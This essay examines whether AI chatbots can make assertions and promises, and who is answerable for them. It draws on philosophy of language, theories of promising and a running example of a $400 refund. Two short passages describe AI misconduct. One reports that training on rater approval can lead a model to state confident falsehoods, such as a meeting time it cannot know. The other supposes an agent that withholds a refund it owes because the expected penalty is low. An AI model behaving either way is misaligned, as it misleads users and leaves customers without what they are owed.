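# Making AI systems answerable for what they say: stakes, continuity and sanctions behind machine assertions and promises

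## How people are bound by what they say, and what is missing when a machine speaks

When a person states a fact or makes a promise, others may hold them to it. They may ask for reasons, complain if the statement proves false, insist that the promise be kept, and expect amends if it isn't. Courts enforce a small part of this practice, and the rest depends on custom, conscience and reputation. AI systems built on language models (programs trained to continue text) now state facts and make promises in the same words, but it is often unclear whether anyone is answerable for what they say. Proposals to make someone answerable range from software that checks a promise before it is sent to sums of money that are forfeited if the promise is broken. These proposals draw on the philosophy of language, computer science and law.

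### What assertions and promises commit a speaker to

An assertion is a statement that something is the case, and a promise is an undertaking to somebody to do something. Philosophers call both speech acts, because the speaker does something by speaking. A speaker who asserts something commits to answering for its truth, and one who promises something commits to doing it. The person addressed can hold the speaker to either commitment.

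The philosopher Neri Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), finds two components in the first kind. One is accountability, which means that the speaker gives other people permission to sanction them if the claim turns out to be false, though people need not do so and often let it pass. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, from whom the idea descends, compared asserting to signing a contract, with a way out for anyone who has "a definite and sufficient excuse". The penalties are mostly informal. People blame the speaker and listen less readily next time.

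The other component is discursive responsibility, the duty to respond when somebody legitimately challenges the claim. A guest who says that Prospero has brought some Prosecco must be able to respond if asked "Is that true?" He can give grounds, name the person who told him, or take the claim back. A guesser has a weaker duty. Somebody who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" should be ready for "What makes you think that?", but can dismiss "Do you really know that?", since he never claimed to know. On Marsili's definition, a speaker commits to a proposition by performing an act that makes the speaker both accountable and discursively responsible for it. To assert the proposition, the speaker must also explicitly present it as true.

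A promise differs from an assertion in what the speaker owes and who can cancel the obligation. A speaker who takes back an assertion no longer has to defend it, but only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* (2026), a study of language models in simulated workplace chats, applies this rule regardless of rank, so a manager cannot waive a promise made to a junior colleague. In the study, smaller models continued to keep promises after the recipient had released them, larger ones dropped a promise when anyone directly released them from it, and nearly all complied when a bystander reinstated one. The workplace was synthetic and its replies scripted, so the rates may not carry over to real offices, but the pattern suggests that a model can produce the wording of a promise without tracking what is owed to whom.

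The hearer gains the right to demand reasons for a claim, performance of a promise, and repair if either goes wrong. This makes it safer for her to rely on a statement, which means acting on the basis that it is true or binding. If she books a holiday because she was promised a payment, and the payment never comes, she need not bear the loss alone.

This power of a statement to change what the speaker owes and what the hearer may demand is its normative force. It differs from the likelihood that things will turn out as stated, though the two are easy to confuse. A passenger who has seen the 8.15 bus arrive on time every day for a year has very good reason to expect it tomorrow, but that gives her no claim against anyone. A man who has missed his sister's last three birthdays and promises to come to the next one owes it to her to be there, even if he is unlikely to come.

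### Continuity, stakes and sanctions

Suppose a roofer looks at a stain on a bedroom ceiling and tells the homeowner, "The water is getting in round the chimney. I'll be back on Thursday to fix it." She has made one assertion and one promise, and three background facts let the homeowner act on them.

The first is continuity, which means that the speaker is still there when she must answer for what she said. On Thursday the woman will still have the same name and telephone number, and she will remember the ceiling. If she had given a false name and left town, the owner would have the same grievance but no way to bring it to her.

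She also has stakes, meaning what a speaker could lose if the statement is false or the promise is broken. She could lose her fee, her business and her local reputation. A roofer who has already been paid and retires next week is just as continuous a person but has less to lose, so the owner would be right to worry more about whether she will keep her promise for Thursday.

A sanction is a penalty that people impose on someone for breaking a norm, from open criticism to damages or exclusion. If the roofer breaks her promise, the owner can withhold the fee, warn the neighbours or go to court. Losing her ladder in a storm would also cost her money, but it wouldn't be a sanction, because nobody would be holding her to a norm. Sanctions connect the stakes to the promise. If nobody were allowed to dock her fee or criticise her work, she could break her word without risking her pay or reputation.

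Continuity, stakes and sanctions are distinct from the commitment itself. The roofer who leaves town has still broken a promise, and the owner may still blame her, though the blame will never reach her. The three give the owner a way to act on her rights and the roofer a reason besides conscience to turn up. Marsili treats reputational costs as central to keeping speakers from false claims, and so to keeping assertion useful at all. Theories of assertion and promise differ on whether a speaker who never had any of the three could take on a commitment in the first place.

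### What an AI agent is made of

Suppose a customer who has returned a faulty appliance opens the chat window on the shop's website and reads, "You will have your $400 refund by Friday." If a human clerk had typed those words, the clerk would clearly be the speaker, but with a chatbot several things could count as the speaker.

The lowest layer is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The developer, the company that builds the model, first trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and to suit human raters. The operator, here the shop, deploys the model with instructions that the customer never sees, which perhaps include the returns policy. The operator may also connect tools, programs that the model's output can trigger, such as the one that sends payments. It may add a memory, a store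 of earlier exchanges that the controlling software feeds back in as text. An AI agent is a language model with instructions, tools and often memory, so that it can act as well as talk. The parts that determine the agent's behaviour make up its configuration.

*Agent Identity Evals* (2025), a paper on measuring the identity of such agents, describes how they run. A prompt states what the agent is and what it is for. At each step the software adds earlier output to the prompt, in full or condensed, sometimes with records from an outside database, and treats the model's next output as the agent's next message or action. Because the model samples its tokens from a probability distribution, the same question can get different answers on different runs, such as "by Friday" for one customer and "within ten working days" for another.

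Many copies of a model also run at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies among other things whether AI systems could have welfare, says that a chatbot's user talks to "a series of clones". Commercial services spread requests over many identical servers, and each processor works on many customers' requests almost at once. A customer's second question can go to a different machine from the first. That machine reads the conversation so far and continues it. The instance that produced the word "Friday" may have no part in the reply when the customer writes back on Saturday.

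The script of a conversation is weak evidence of who said what. Rethink Priorities points out that programmers can insert lines labelled as the assistant's that the model never produced, and the model processes them just as it does its own. The output also need not express any view the model holds. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on text about a fictional system named Pangolin that always answered in German. When a script then named Pangolin as the next speaker, the model continued in German. Rethink Priorities thinks the model was predicting how Pangolin would talk, with no sign that it identified itself as Pangolin. It allows that a model might work more like a method actor, who predicts a character's lines by adopting the character's viewpoint, but sees no strong reason to assume so.

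Some philosophers nevertheless think that a chatbot user is talking to a definite entity. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware instance, the virtual instance and the conversation thread. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory, a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *What's it like to be a chat* (Keeling and Street, 2026) reports the opposing view, that such characters are projections in the user's mind. The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends that view and points out that several models may share the work behind a single character.

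The blog post criticizes Chalmers for dwelling on the mechanics and leaving out experience. For a customer waiting for $400, the mechanics are what matter, and they are not encouraging even if Chalmers is right. An entity tied to a conversation lasts only as long as somebody keeps the record of that conversation. It may have some continuity, but it has no bank account and no business to lose. Holding the weights to the debt works no better, since they may be serving thousands of other businesses at once. The shop can also replace the whole configuration on Thursday night.

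### Roy's argument: speech without a speaker who can lose

Deb Roy, who directs the Center for Constructive Communication at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote about this gap in *Words Without Consequence*, a February 2026 essay in The Atlantic. Roy (2026) argues that chatbots successfully perform speech acts but take on no obligation by doing so.

He draws on J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher whose work founded the modern study of speech acts. Austin divided the ways a speech act can go wrong into misfires and abuses. In a misfire, the speaker fails to perform the act, as when a passer-by with no authority pronounces two people married. In an abuse, the speaker performs the act but it is hollow, as when a borrower promises to repay a loan with no intention of doing so. The chatbot's refund message does not look like a misfire, because the customer understands it as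 a promise and plans around it. It does not fit well among the abuses either. The insincere borrower still owes the money, and his bad faith, if anything, strengthens the lender's complaint, but in the chatbot's case there may be no bad faith and no one who owes the refund.

Roy's reason is that the usual penalties have nothing to act on. In a passage that MIT News reproduces, he writes that social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation "presuppose a continuous agent whose future can be made worse", and that language models offer "no such locus". That sentence includes all three background facts from the roofer example: the speaker lasts, can be made worse off, and can be penalized by others. The MIT Media Lab's *Deb Roy* page describes the resulting promises, apologies and advice as "behaviorally fluent but morally empty". In a passage that his nonprofit Cortico quotes from the essay,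 Roy also warns that people who talk to these models learn over time to accept "words without ownership". This prediction about people's habits is much harder to establish than his point about the missing speaker.

An obvious reply is that the shop is a continuous agent with money and a reputation to lose, and the customer can sue it. Roy doubts that accountability can simply pass to companies and regulators in this way. The doubt is convincing for some kinds of speech. A company can pay compensation for bad advice, but it cannot give the reasons behind the advice if nobody there ever had any, and an apology that no one decided to make means little. The doubt is much less convincing for the refund, because the customer wants $400 and does not much care who feels morally bound to pay it. Employers routinely answer for things their clerks said without consulting them, and a Canadian tribunal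 has held an airline to what its chatbot told a passenger.

Roy's own remedies are authorship, traceability and clear liability, and each needs a person or an organisation that can be held responsible. His doubt is therefore easiest to understand as a warning that companies will not become responsible unless someone creates a way to hold them so. This fits his later view, reported in *Q&A* (Dizikes, 2026), an interview for MIT's news office, that someone should be answerable for every piece of text in public life, whatever produced it. In the group discussions that his centre helps to run, AI tools look for themes in what people say, and participants can check and override the output at each key step, so that a person is responsible for every public comment. This can work for a civic meeting, but a shop that runs a chatbot to avoid paying people to read every message will not adopt it unless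 something forces it to.

### A refund by Friday

Many things would have to be true before the customer could hold somebody to "You will have your $400 refund by Friday".

1. The sentence counts as a promise, or at least as an assertion that somebody must answer for. "I can process refunds" describes an ability and promises nothing.
2. It is somebody's promise: the shop's, the developer's, or conceivably the agent's own.
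3. If it is the shop's, the shop gave the chatbot authority to promise refunds of that size, or let customers reasonably believe that it had.
4. Something can carry it out. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on agents that promise what they cannot deliver, looks at an agent's tools and at four further properties: whether it can act after its turn in the conversation has ended, schedule later actions, remember across sessions, and create obligations for third parties. A chatbot with no payment tool, no way to act later and no line to the accounts department has produced a sentence about Friday and nothing else.
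5. Whoever made the promise still exists the following week, and the customer can find them.
6. A record shows what the message said and when, and the customer can get at it or has kept her own.
7. When she complains, she reaches someone who can explain what happened and has the power to put it right.
8. That party has something to lose, and she, or a court or her card company, can make them lose it.

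The customer can get her $400 with hardly any of this in place. If the shop's system pays out automatically three days after it logs a return, she gets the money whether or not anyone promised it. But if a solvent shop authorised its chatbot to promise refunds and forgot to connect the payment tool, it owes her $400 that the chatbot had no way to send, even though nearly all of this was in place.

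Any proposed mechanism therefore raises two questions: whom it binds (the agent, the shop, the developer or nobody), and whether it creates an obligation or only makes the outcome more likely. Scheduling a payment when the chatbot writes its message makes it likely that the money will arrive on Friday, but does not by itself settle who must pay if the transfer fails. A written undertaking by the shop to honour whatever its chatbot promises does settle that, though it does not help the transfer go through.

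## Whether an AI system can itself assert or promise

A shop can take on its chatbot's obligations by declaring that it will honour whatever the chatbot writes. It is less clear whether the chatbot can take on obligations itself. If asserting requires only producing sentences that people understand and act on, chatbots already assert. But a speaker who asserts or promises also takes on an obligation to the hearer, and philosophers disagree about what an entity must be like to have obligations. Most writers on machines have concentrated on assertion. Promising has a separate, older literature, little of it written with machines in mind, and theories of promising differ on whether a penalty for breach would help.

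### Butlin and Viebahn's two conditions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that current AI systems can assert. They argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it, and that language models fail one condition or the other.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to represent how things are. A thermometer's reading has that job, unlike a dial painted on a nursery wall. A model that has only learned to predict the next token produces text whose function is at most to be a probable continuation, so a common misconception serves as well as the truth if it is what people usually write. Developers then fine-tune some models for "correctness", or for "groundedness", which roughly means agreement with a source. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) explains in detail how this could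 give their outputs a descriptive function. Such fine-tuning favours true and informative sentences, and people keep using the resulting chatbots because they are informative often enough. Similarly, a heart's function is to pump blood because that is why animals have hearts.

Butlin and Viebahn say only that such models "may" meet the condition. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on training with human feedback, supports this caution by pointing to a different function, that of pleasing raters. It gives the example of a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" with no access to a calendar. If raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, training favours sentences that please them, whether or not the sentences are true. On this view, a chatbot scored against checked facts is more likely to have a descriptive function than one scored on customer satisfaction.

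The second condition does most of the work. Butlin and Viebahn take assertion to be a social practice governed by norms, and hold that the norms apply only to speakers whom others can sanction for breaking them. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, being sanctionable involves three things:

1. Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
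3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots satisfy the first condition, because people notice how reliable a chatbot is. Some may satisfy the second, because human judgments of a model's credibility shape its dispositions during fine-tuning. Butlin and Viebahn think that even advanced chatbots fail the third.

They defend the third requirement with a thermometer. Users press a button on it when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its errors and it responds to their tracking, so it meets the first two requirements. Yet it seems absurd to say that the thermometer asserts that the room is at 21 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same comparison with an ordinary broken thermometer. People who stop trusting it protect themselves but do nothing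 bad to it.

Butlin and Viebahn have no full theory of interests, but they think that for lost credibility to be bad for an AI system, the system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its environment. Nobody knows how to make a system conscious by changing its incentives. Caring, however, depends on some views on how a system is organised, and in particular on whether it keeps pursuing an aim and works to avoid whatever would frustrate it. If every wrong reading from a thermometer took a dollar from the account that pays for its batteries, its owner would have a new reason to keep it accurate, but running out of power still wouldn't be bad for the thermometer. An AI agent that spends months building up a business and needs its customers' trust to continue is a harder case. Losing that trust would frustrate some aim, but whether it would be bad for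 the agent, or only for the project that somebody assigned to it, depends on a theory of interests that nobody has settled.

The third requirement is also hard to square with some human speakers. A dying man who tells his nurse where he has hidden the deeds to his house is plainly asserting something, though he has no further use for his credibility. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the kind of being for whom losing credibility can be bad. That seems right, but it limits what attaching a penalty to a particular statement can achieve. If being able to assert depends on the kind of thing the speaker is, a $500 deposit cannot make an asserter of a system for which no loss is bad.

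### Speaking through a proxy

Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, statements produced by a machine that count as assertions by the person or organisation behind it. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to the philosopher Philip Nickel, who compares the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop to ask for a bag of flour. The girl speaks, but her father is the one making the request and is answerable for it.

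A chatbot does not fit comfortably into either of the two kinds of human proxy. The first is a conduit, such as a press officer who reads out a prepared statement and asserts nothing herself. The second is a spokesman who takes questions. He asserts that what he says is his employer's position, and the employer can sanction him if he gets it wrong. A chatbot that composes replies from a returns policy does much the same job as the spokesman, but on Butlin and Viebahn's account nobody can sanction it as the employer sanctions him. It would also be an unusual conduit, since nobody wrote the words it passes on. Williams and Bayne add that the conduit view puts an advanced chatbot on a level with a talking clock.

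This matters less for the refund, because an organisation can endorse statements in advance without choosing their wording. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses its output. A driver who is fined can decide whether to pay without first settling what the machine is. Similarly, a shop that puts a chatbot in charge of returns can become the one who promised $400. General-purpose assistants are the difficult case, because often nobody has endorsed what they say. A developer that warns users that its chatbot makes mistakes has done something close to disowning its statements.

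Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxies fail for a deeper reason, which is that speech creates obligations from one particular party to another. If a neighbour promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, you have a complaint that your other neighbours don't have. This differs from the standard example of a responsibility gap, a situation in which people would normally look for someone to hold responsible but nobody fits. In that example, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Philosophers disagree about whether there was a gap (the human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment), but anybody can demand that someone answer for her death.

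Löhr imagines an assistant that tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, when that is the start time in Hong Kong. The assistant apologises and promises to be more careful about the time. The user naturally addresses her complaint to the assistant, since it made both the statement and the promise. Löhr argues that people can't make sense of such exchanges without ascribing the commitments to the chatbot itself, although it doesn't seem able to bear them. So either chatbots don't really speak, in which case people have no vocabulary for what they do, or people must broaden their notion of responsibility to include chatbots, which is the option he prefers.

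A proxy can still take on an obligation owed to a particular hearer. If the girl takes the flour on credit, her father owes the money to that shopkeeper and to no one else, though the two never spoke. Löhr's argument is more convincing about the assistant's promise to be more careful. A manufacturer can refund the cinema ticket, but this promise concerns the speaker's future conduct, so the manufacturer can keep it only by changing the system. As with other bad advice from a chatbot, the company may also be unable to explain to the user why the assistant gave it. A proxy can therefore fill the gap when the hearer wants payment or performance from somebody. It does so much less well when she wants the speaker itself to explain or improve, and broadening the meaning of "responsible" wouldn't give her either of these.

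### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne think both camps are partly right. They answer those who dismiss chatbot assertion by pointing out that chatbots switch between modes, such as asking questions, giving warnings, quoting people and pretending. When researchers complain that a model "hallucinates", they assume that it presented a falsehood as a fact, and they don't complain about false sentences in a short story that a user asked for. Chatbots also behave much like speakers who have committed themselves. They usually defend what they have said, explain it, avoid flatly contradicting it in the next message, and withdraw it when shown that it is unsupported.

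But Williams and Bayne conclude only that chatbots are "proto-asserters", with some of an asserter's features, or with all of them in a weak form. They compare chatbots to toddlers. A child who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, though she may understand less of it and care little about her reputation for accuracy. They argue that learning to assert is like learning to walk, with no exact moment at which the child begins to do it, and that she is a proto-asserter in the meantime. They deny that chatbots resemble toddlers in most other ways.

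This lets them treat several objections as evidence of partial capacities. A blind person can partly grasp the word "red" by knowing how it connects with other words, and a model trained on text may do the same. Models may also partly have beliefs. In two models of the LLaMA family, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The evidence for intentions is weaker, and consists of researchers making a model start or stop a task, such as translating into Spanish, by manipulating its internal states.

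They also have a good reply about the thermometer. Besides interests, it lacks nearly everything else that goes with asserting. It can't defend a reading, switch from stating to joking, or understand anything. The example therefore doesn't show that the missing interests are what matters. If an engineer added those other abilities, the intuition that the device couldn't even proto-assert would weaken. But the engineer could add them all without making any loss bad for the machine, and Butlin and Viebahn would say that it still couldn't be sanctioned.

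Green and Michel reject degrees altogether, arguing that one either asserts, promises or bets, or one doesn't. Williams and Bayne's graded view is more plausible as an account of how children acquire language, but less useful for deciding who owes what, since a person either owes $400 or doesn't. When a three-year-old says "I'll buy it", a shopkeeper doesn't hold her to it but looks for a parent. Her family may well treat her as answerable before she fully is, because that is how she learns to be. A developer who corrects a model is doing something comparable, but the customer whom the model misled usually has no part in the correction.

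Two other responses to the dispute would change how people describe chatbots without changing much about what they owe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talking to them as make-believe, in which the user plays along with a character who can assert things. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. A promise made within a game also binds nobody outside it, and a customer waiting for a refund is not engaged in make-believe. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, predict that theories of assertion will prove too human-centred, but that philosophers could abstract from them a notion that fits machines. They leave that work to others, and one of the two doubts that assertion is a useful category at all. A new definition would still have to give the hearer a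 claim on somebody, as the old one does.

### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), the computational linguist David Schlangen distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. An image-captioning model learns from labelled pictures to output "there is a tiger" when a picture contains one. If it is accurate, it conforms to a norm for using the word "tiger". A person who says "There is a tiger" also commits herself to there being one, and to having a reason to think so. If a friend objects that it's only his large tabby cat, she can look again, admit the mistake, or argue about what tigers look like. She can even dispute the norm itself, by asking who says the word must be used that way.

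This sort of correction is common in ordinary conversation. Schlangen cites a study across several languages in which speakers tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and another in which about half of small infants' attempts at communication led to some repair. He also considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would be indistinguishable from a participant. He answers that accuracy presupposes a settled standard, which most words lack. For example, two gardeners can agree on every fact about a plant and still disagree about whether it's a weed.

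AI systems have changed since Schlangen's paper, which opens with the example of a text-only version of GPT-3. When a user held two objects up to the screen and asked which was green, it replied that the colour green is refreshing and vibrant. Later chatbots process images, ask what the user meant and argue over definitions. If participation is a set of conversational skills, they have acquired many of them.

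In the 2025 talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen argues that skills aren't enough for assertion. Assertion requires commitment, a commitment must be able to have consequences when broken, and only a person, with reasons to care for itself, can suffer them. A chatbot belongs to somebody else, who maintains it and can restore it from a backup, and it's often unclear whether its name refers to one running copy or to all of them. He concludes that chatbots produce only a lookalike of assertion, which can change what a hearer believes without entitling her to rely on it. If she tells someone that the bank opens on Sundays and is challenged, she can refer the challenger to the friend who told her, but if she heard it from a chatbot, she has to answer for the claim alone.

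Schlangen considers whether the consequences could be added. Developers give their models names, and customers can abandon a model that gives bad answers, or its developer can retrain it. He allows that this produces "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". If a model promises a thousand refunds and three go unpaid, its overall reputation may be excellent, but those three customers still have no remedy of their own. Schlangen's earlier paper gives the practical alternative that organisations deploying such systems must take on the "commitments" themselves.

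### Standing that other speakers confer

All these arguments look for something in the speaker, whereas the American philosopher Robert Brandom looks at how other people treat the speaker. In a passage that Schlangen quotes, Brandom describes being committed as a social status, created by a community's practices of "taking and treating" individuals as committed. On this view, nobody could find a commitment by examining the speaker alone. Speakers keep a kind of score on one another. When someone makes a claim, the others note that she must now defend it, and if nobody challenges it, they may take it for granted in what follows.

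Schlangen uses the passage to support his case against chatbots, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If communities create commitments by treating speakers as committed, they could begin to treat AI agents that way. They could record an agent's claims, demand grounds for them, and stop accepting its word when the grounds are missing. These penalties would help give the agent its standing, and nobody would first have to establish that it had interests. Of all the accounts of assertion, this one offers the most to anyone hoping to make AI agents answerable by building institutions around them.

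Brandom's account still has limits, because it requires scorekeepers to make commitments of their own as well as track other people's. A parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things commits itself to nothing, because it can't see what follows from the word or hold anyone else to a claim. Language models are much better than parrots at inference, but it is uncertain how well they track who is committed to what, as their obedience to the bystander in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* suggests. A community could treat such a system as a full participant anyway, but it could do the same with the thermometer, and a user given a wrong reading would still have nothing to collect. Treating a system as committed changes the hearer's position only if she can act on the claim this gives her.

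### Respect and other minds

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues from moral psychology that chatbots can't assert. On his account, when a speaker successfully passes on knowledge by asserting something, speaker and hearer are cooperating, and the speaker takes proper account of the hearer's purpose in the conversation, an attitude he calls discursive respect. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, respect creates a duty to return it, because somebody who benefits from another's respect and gives none back is "mooching". If chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them respect in return. Almotahari maintains that users don't owe them this, so chatbots must lack the attitude and can't cooperate in the way assertion requires.

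Almotahari can also answer a common objection. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since the passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari thinks the important difference is how they learn it. If the computer's announcement works through cooperation, the argument about respect applies to it as well. If it doesn't, the passengers probably learn from it as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

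The argument depends heavily on the premise that people owe chatbots no respect. Brown cites Eric Schwitzgebel's view that nobody, including experts, can tell whether AI systems are conscious, and that this won't change soon. Readers who share that uncertainty may be unsure of the premise too. The conclusion is also hard to apply to commitments, because Almotahari deliberately considers only ideal cases. A swindler who despises the people he talks to isn't conversing cooperatively, but they may still hold him to everything he says. Even if the argument shows that chatbots aren't the conversational partners they appear to be, it could leave open whether anyone has to answer for what they say.

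A related objection is that asserting requires a theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people think. On Paul Grice's classic account, a speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to have this recognition as part of her reason for the belief. Williams and Bayne cite tests in which models reasoned about other minds only unreliably, but those tests date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about later systems. Their other response, which holds up better, is that adults seldom reason so elaborately in everyday conversation and children under three perhaps can't, so a requirement this strict would exclude a good deal of human speech.

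### Where the obligation of a promise comes from

A promise can be sincere and well informed when it is made and still be broken later, so a theory of promising has to explain why the speaker must keep it even if she changes her mind. Philosophers have offered several explanations, and sanctions play a different part in each.

The oldest of these theories treats promising as a social practice. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that promises bind only because people have adopted a useful convention. Someone who uses the words "I promise", he wrote, "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure". This sounds much like a scheme for making AI agents trustworthy, in which each agent has a lasting name, its failures are published, and customers can refuse to deal with it. Hume's theory offers no obvious reason against extending the practice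 to agents with something to lose, if people found that useful.

John Rawls's version, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is harder for an AI system to satisfy. Rawls thought that fairness obliges people who voluntarily accept the benefits of a just practice, such as promising, to do their part in it. Someone who gets a loan because others keep their promises may not then break her own. An agent that gains nothing from being believed has accepted no benefit, even if it has put up a deposit it could lose. The shop does gain, because customers buy more readily when they trust its word on refunds, so fairness requires it to honour the refund with or without a deposit.

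T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), derives the obligation to keep a promise from the assurance the speaker gives. Suppose a woman knows that her friend wants to be sure of a lift to the airport, she deliberately leads him to count on her for one, and both of them understand that she is doing this. She must then drive him unless he releases her or she has some special justification. On Scanlon's view, the wrong in failing to do so lies in how she treats him, and it could occur among people who had no convention of promising.

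Penalties could help this account meet an objection. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued in 2003 that the account risks being circular. The friend feels assured because he thinks she is obliged to come, but she is supposed to be obliged because he feels assured. A deposit could break the circle by giving him grounds for confidence that don't depend on her being obliged. But Scanlon also requires the speaker to know what the friend wants and aim to reassure him, and a deposit supplies neither the knowledge nor the aim. It is doubtful that an agent with only the faint counterparts of intentions that Williams and Bayne describe meets those conditions, though a shop that sets up the deposit to win its customers' confidence easily does.

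According to a third theory, to promise is to use a power to bind oneself. Joseph Raz held that a speaker who promises communicates an intention to take on an obligation by that very act, much as signing a will changes who inherits. David Owens argues that people have an interest in having the authority to decide what others will do, as well as in knowing what they will do, and that a promise gives the hearer some of that authority.

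Penalties can't give AI agents the power to undertake obligations, just as fining twelve-year-olds for voting carelessly wouldn't give them the right to vote. Somebody would first have to confer the power, as legislatures have given companies the power to make contracts. Penalties could then enforce the obligations that agents undertook. One possible reason to confer the power is that, on Owens's view, a customer offered a refund by a shop's chatbot has an interest in being entitled to insist on it, whatever the chatbot is like inside. But she could insist just as well, and probably with more success, if her right were against the shop.

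Brendan de Kenessey, in *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation* (2020), argues that to promise is to propose a joint decision. When two people decide together what to do, one can propose that she will do a certain thing. If the other accepts, they have made the decision together, and she may no longer reverse it by herself. For example, if one camper says "I'll bring the tent" and the other accepts, the first may not later decide alone to leave it at home.

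An AI agent arranging a delivery follows the same steps. It proposes Friday, the customer accepts, and the agent confirms. Whether they have decided together depends on what happens next, because a party to a joint decision treats the question as closed and consults the other person before reopening it. Training that penalised an agent for changing plans without consulting the customer might instil something like this pattern, so sanctions could contribute more here than they do on Raz's view. They would develop the ability to decide jointly, much as scolding a child for abandoning a game does. But the agent would have to keep following the pattern after the conversation ends, and would have to know whose agreement counts. It is also disputable whether a system trained to leave a decision in place has made that decision jointly.

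### Being obliged and having an obligation

The main objection to relying on penalties comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a threat of harm is neither enough to create an obligation nor necessary for one. If a gunman orders someone to hand over his money, the victim is obliged to do it, Hart said, but has no obligation to. By contrast, a man called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he is certain that nobody will ever catch him.

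An agent that keeps its promises to avoid losing money looks like someone handing money to a gunman or paying for a service. Suppose an agent that only minimises cost owes a $400 refund and will forfeit a $500 deposit if it doesn't pay and the customer complains successfully. It estimates that 70% of customers will do so, which makes the expected penalty $350, so it keeps the $400. If the deposit is raised to $600, the expected penalty becomes $420, and the agent pays. The larger deposit changes what the customer can expect, but it is hard to believe that it creates an obligation that wasn't there before.

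Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes sanctions, which are penalties for doing what is forbidden, from prices, which are payments for doing what is permitted. The same sum can be either, and people sometimes mistake one for the other. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents often arrived late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Lateness there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents who had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting came to think of the extra time as something they could buy. The study was small and its subjects were human, but it gives some reason to doubt that attaching a penalty to a norm always strengthens it.

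Defenders of penalties can use Hart's distinction, because it implies that whether somebody has an obligation doesn't depend on why they comply. Many people repay loans only because they fear the courts, but they still owe the money. So showing that an AI agent acts only to avoid losses doesn't prove that it lacks obligations. To prove that, one would have to show that nothing else could ground them, and theories of promising disagree about that.

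The defenders can also say that a sanction is more than an unpleasant consequence. Hart himself thought that a rule imposes an obligation when people press strongly for conformity to it, and that those who accept a rule regard a breach as a reason for criticism as well as a sign that criticism is coming. Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses condemnation, while a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, needn't. On this view, whether people hold an agent to a promise or just impose a cost depends on how they take its $500. They hold it to a promise if the customer complains and somebody hears the agent's side or its operator's, finds no excuse, and declares the deposit forfeit because the agent broke its word. They just impose a cost if a program deducts the money at midnight whenever a payment hasn't gone through.

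The view that sanctions express norms explains well what they do among people who share a practice. Each hearing over a machine's promise reminds operators and customers that it is still a promise, and helps to keep alive the expectation that it will be honoured. The view is less convincing about the agent itself, because people condemn somebody partly so that he will understand what he did. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of AI accountability that draws on interviews with practitioners, calls the process "conceptually incomplete" when it is directed at an actor that can't understand, experience or internalise the consequences. One engineering manager told the researchers that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". In such cases a sanction can express the norm to everyone except the agent that broke it. Penalties may still change how the agent behaves, but that is a separate matter from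 whether it can be blamed.

### What companies show about promising without feelings

Companies make promises all the time, though a company feels neither guilt nor the loss of its money. A bank still owes its depositors their money, so obligation cannot require feelings. The philosopher Christian List draws a parallel between companies and machines that supports the case for AI. Brown reports his view that agency can have biological, electronic or social "hardware". On this view, a system is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both. List doubts that AI systems without consciousness could have rights for their own sake, but says that some rights are derivative. The law gives companies rights to protect people's interests, and could in principle do the same with machines. A legislature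 could also impose obligations on an AI agent to protect those who rely on it.

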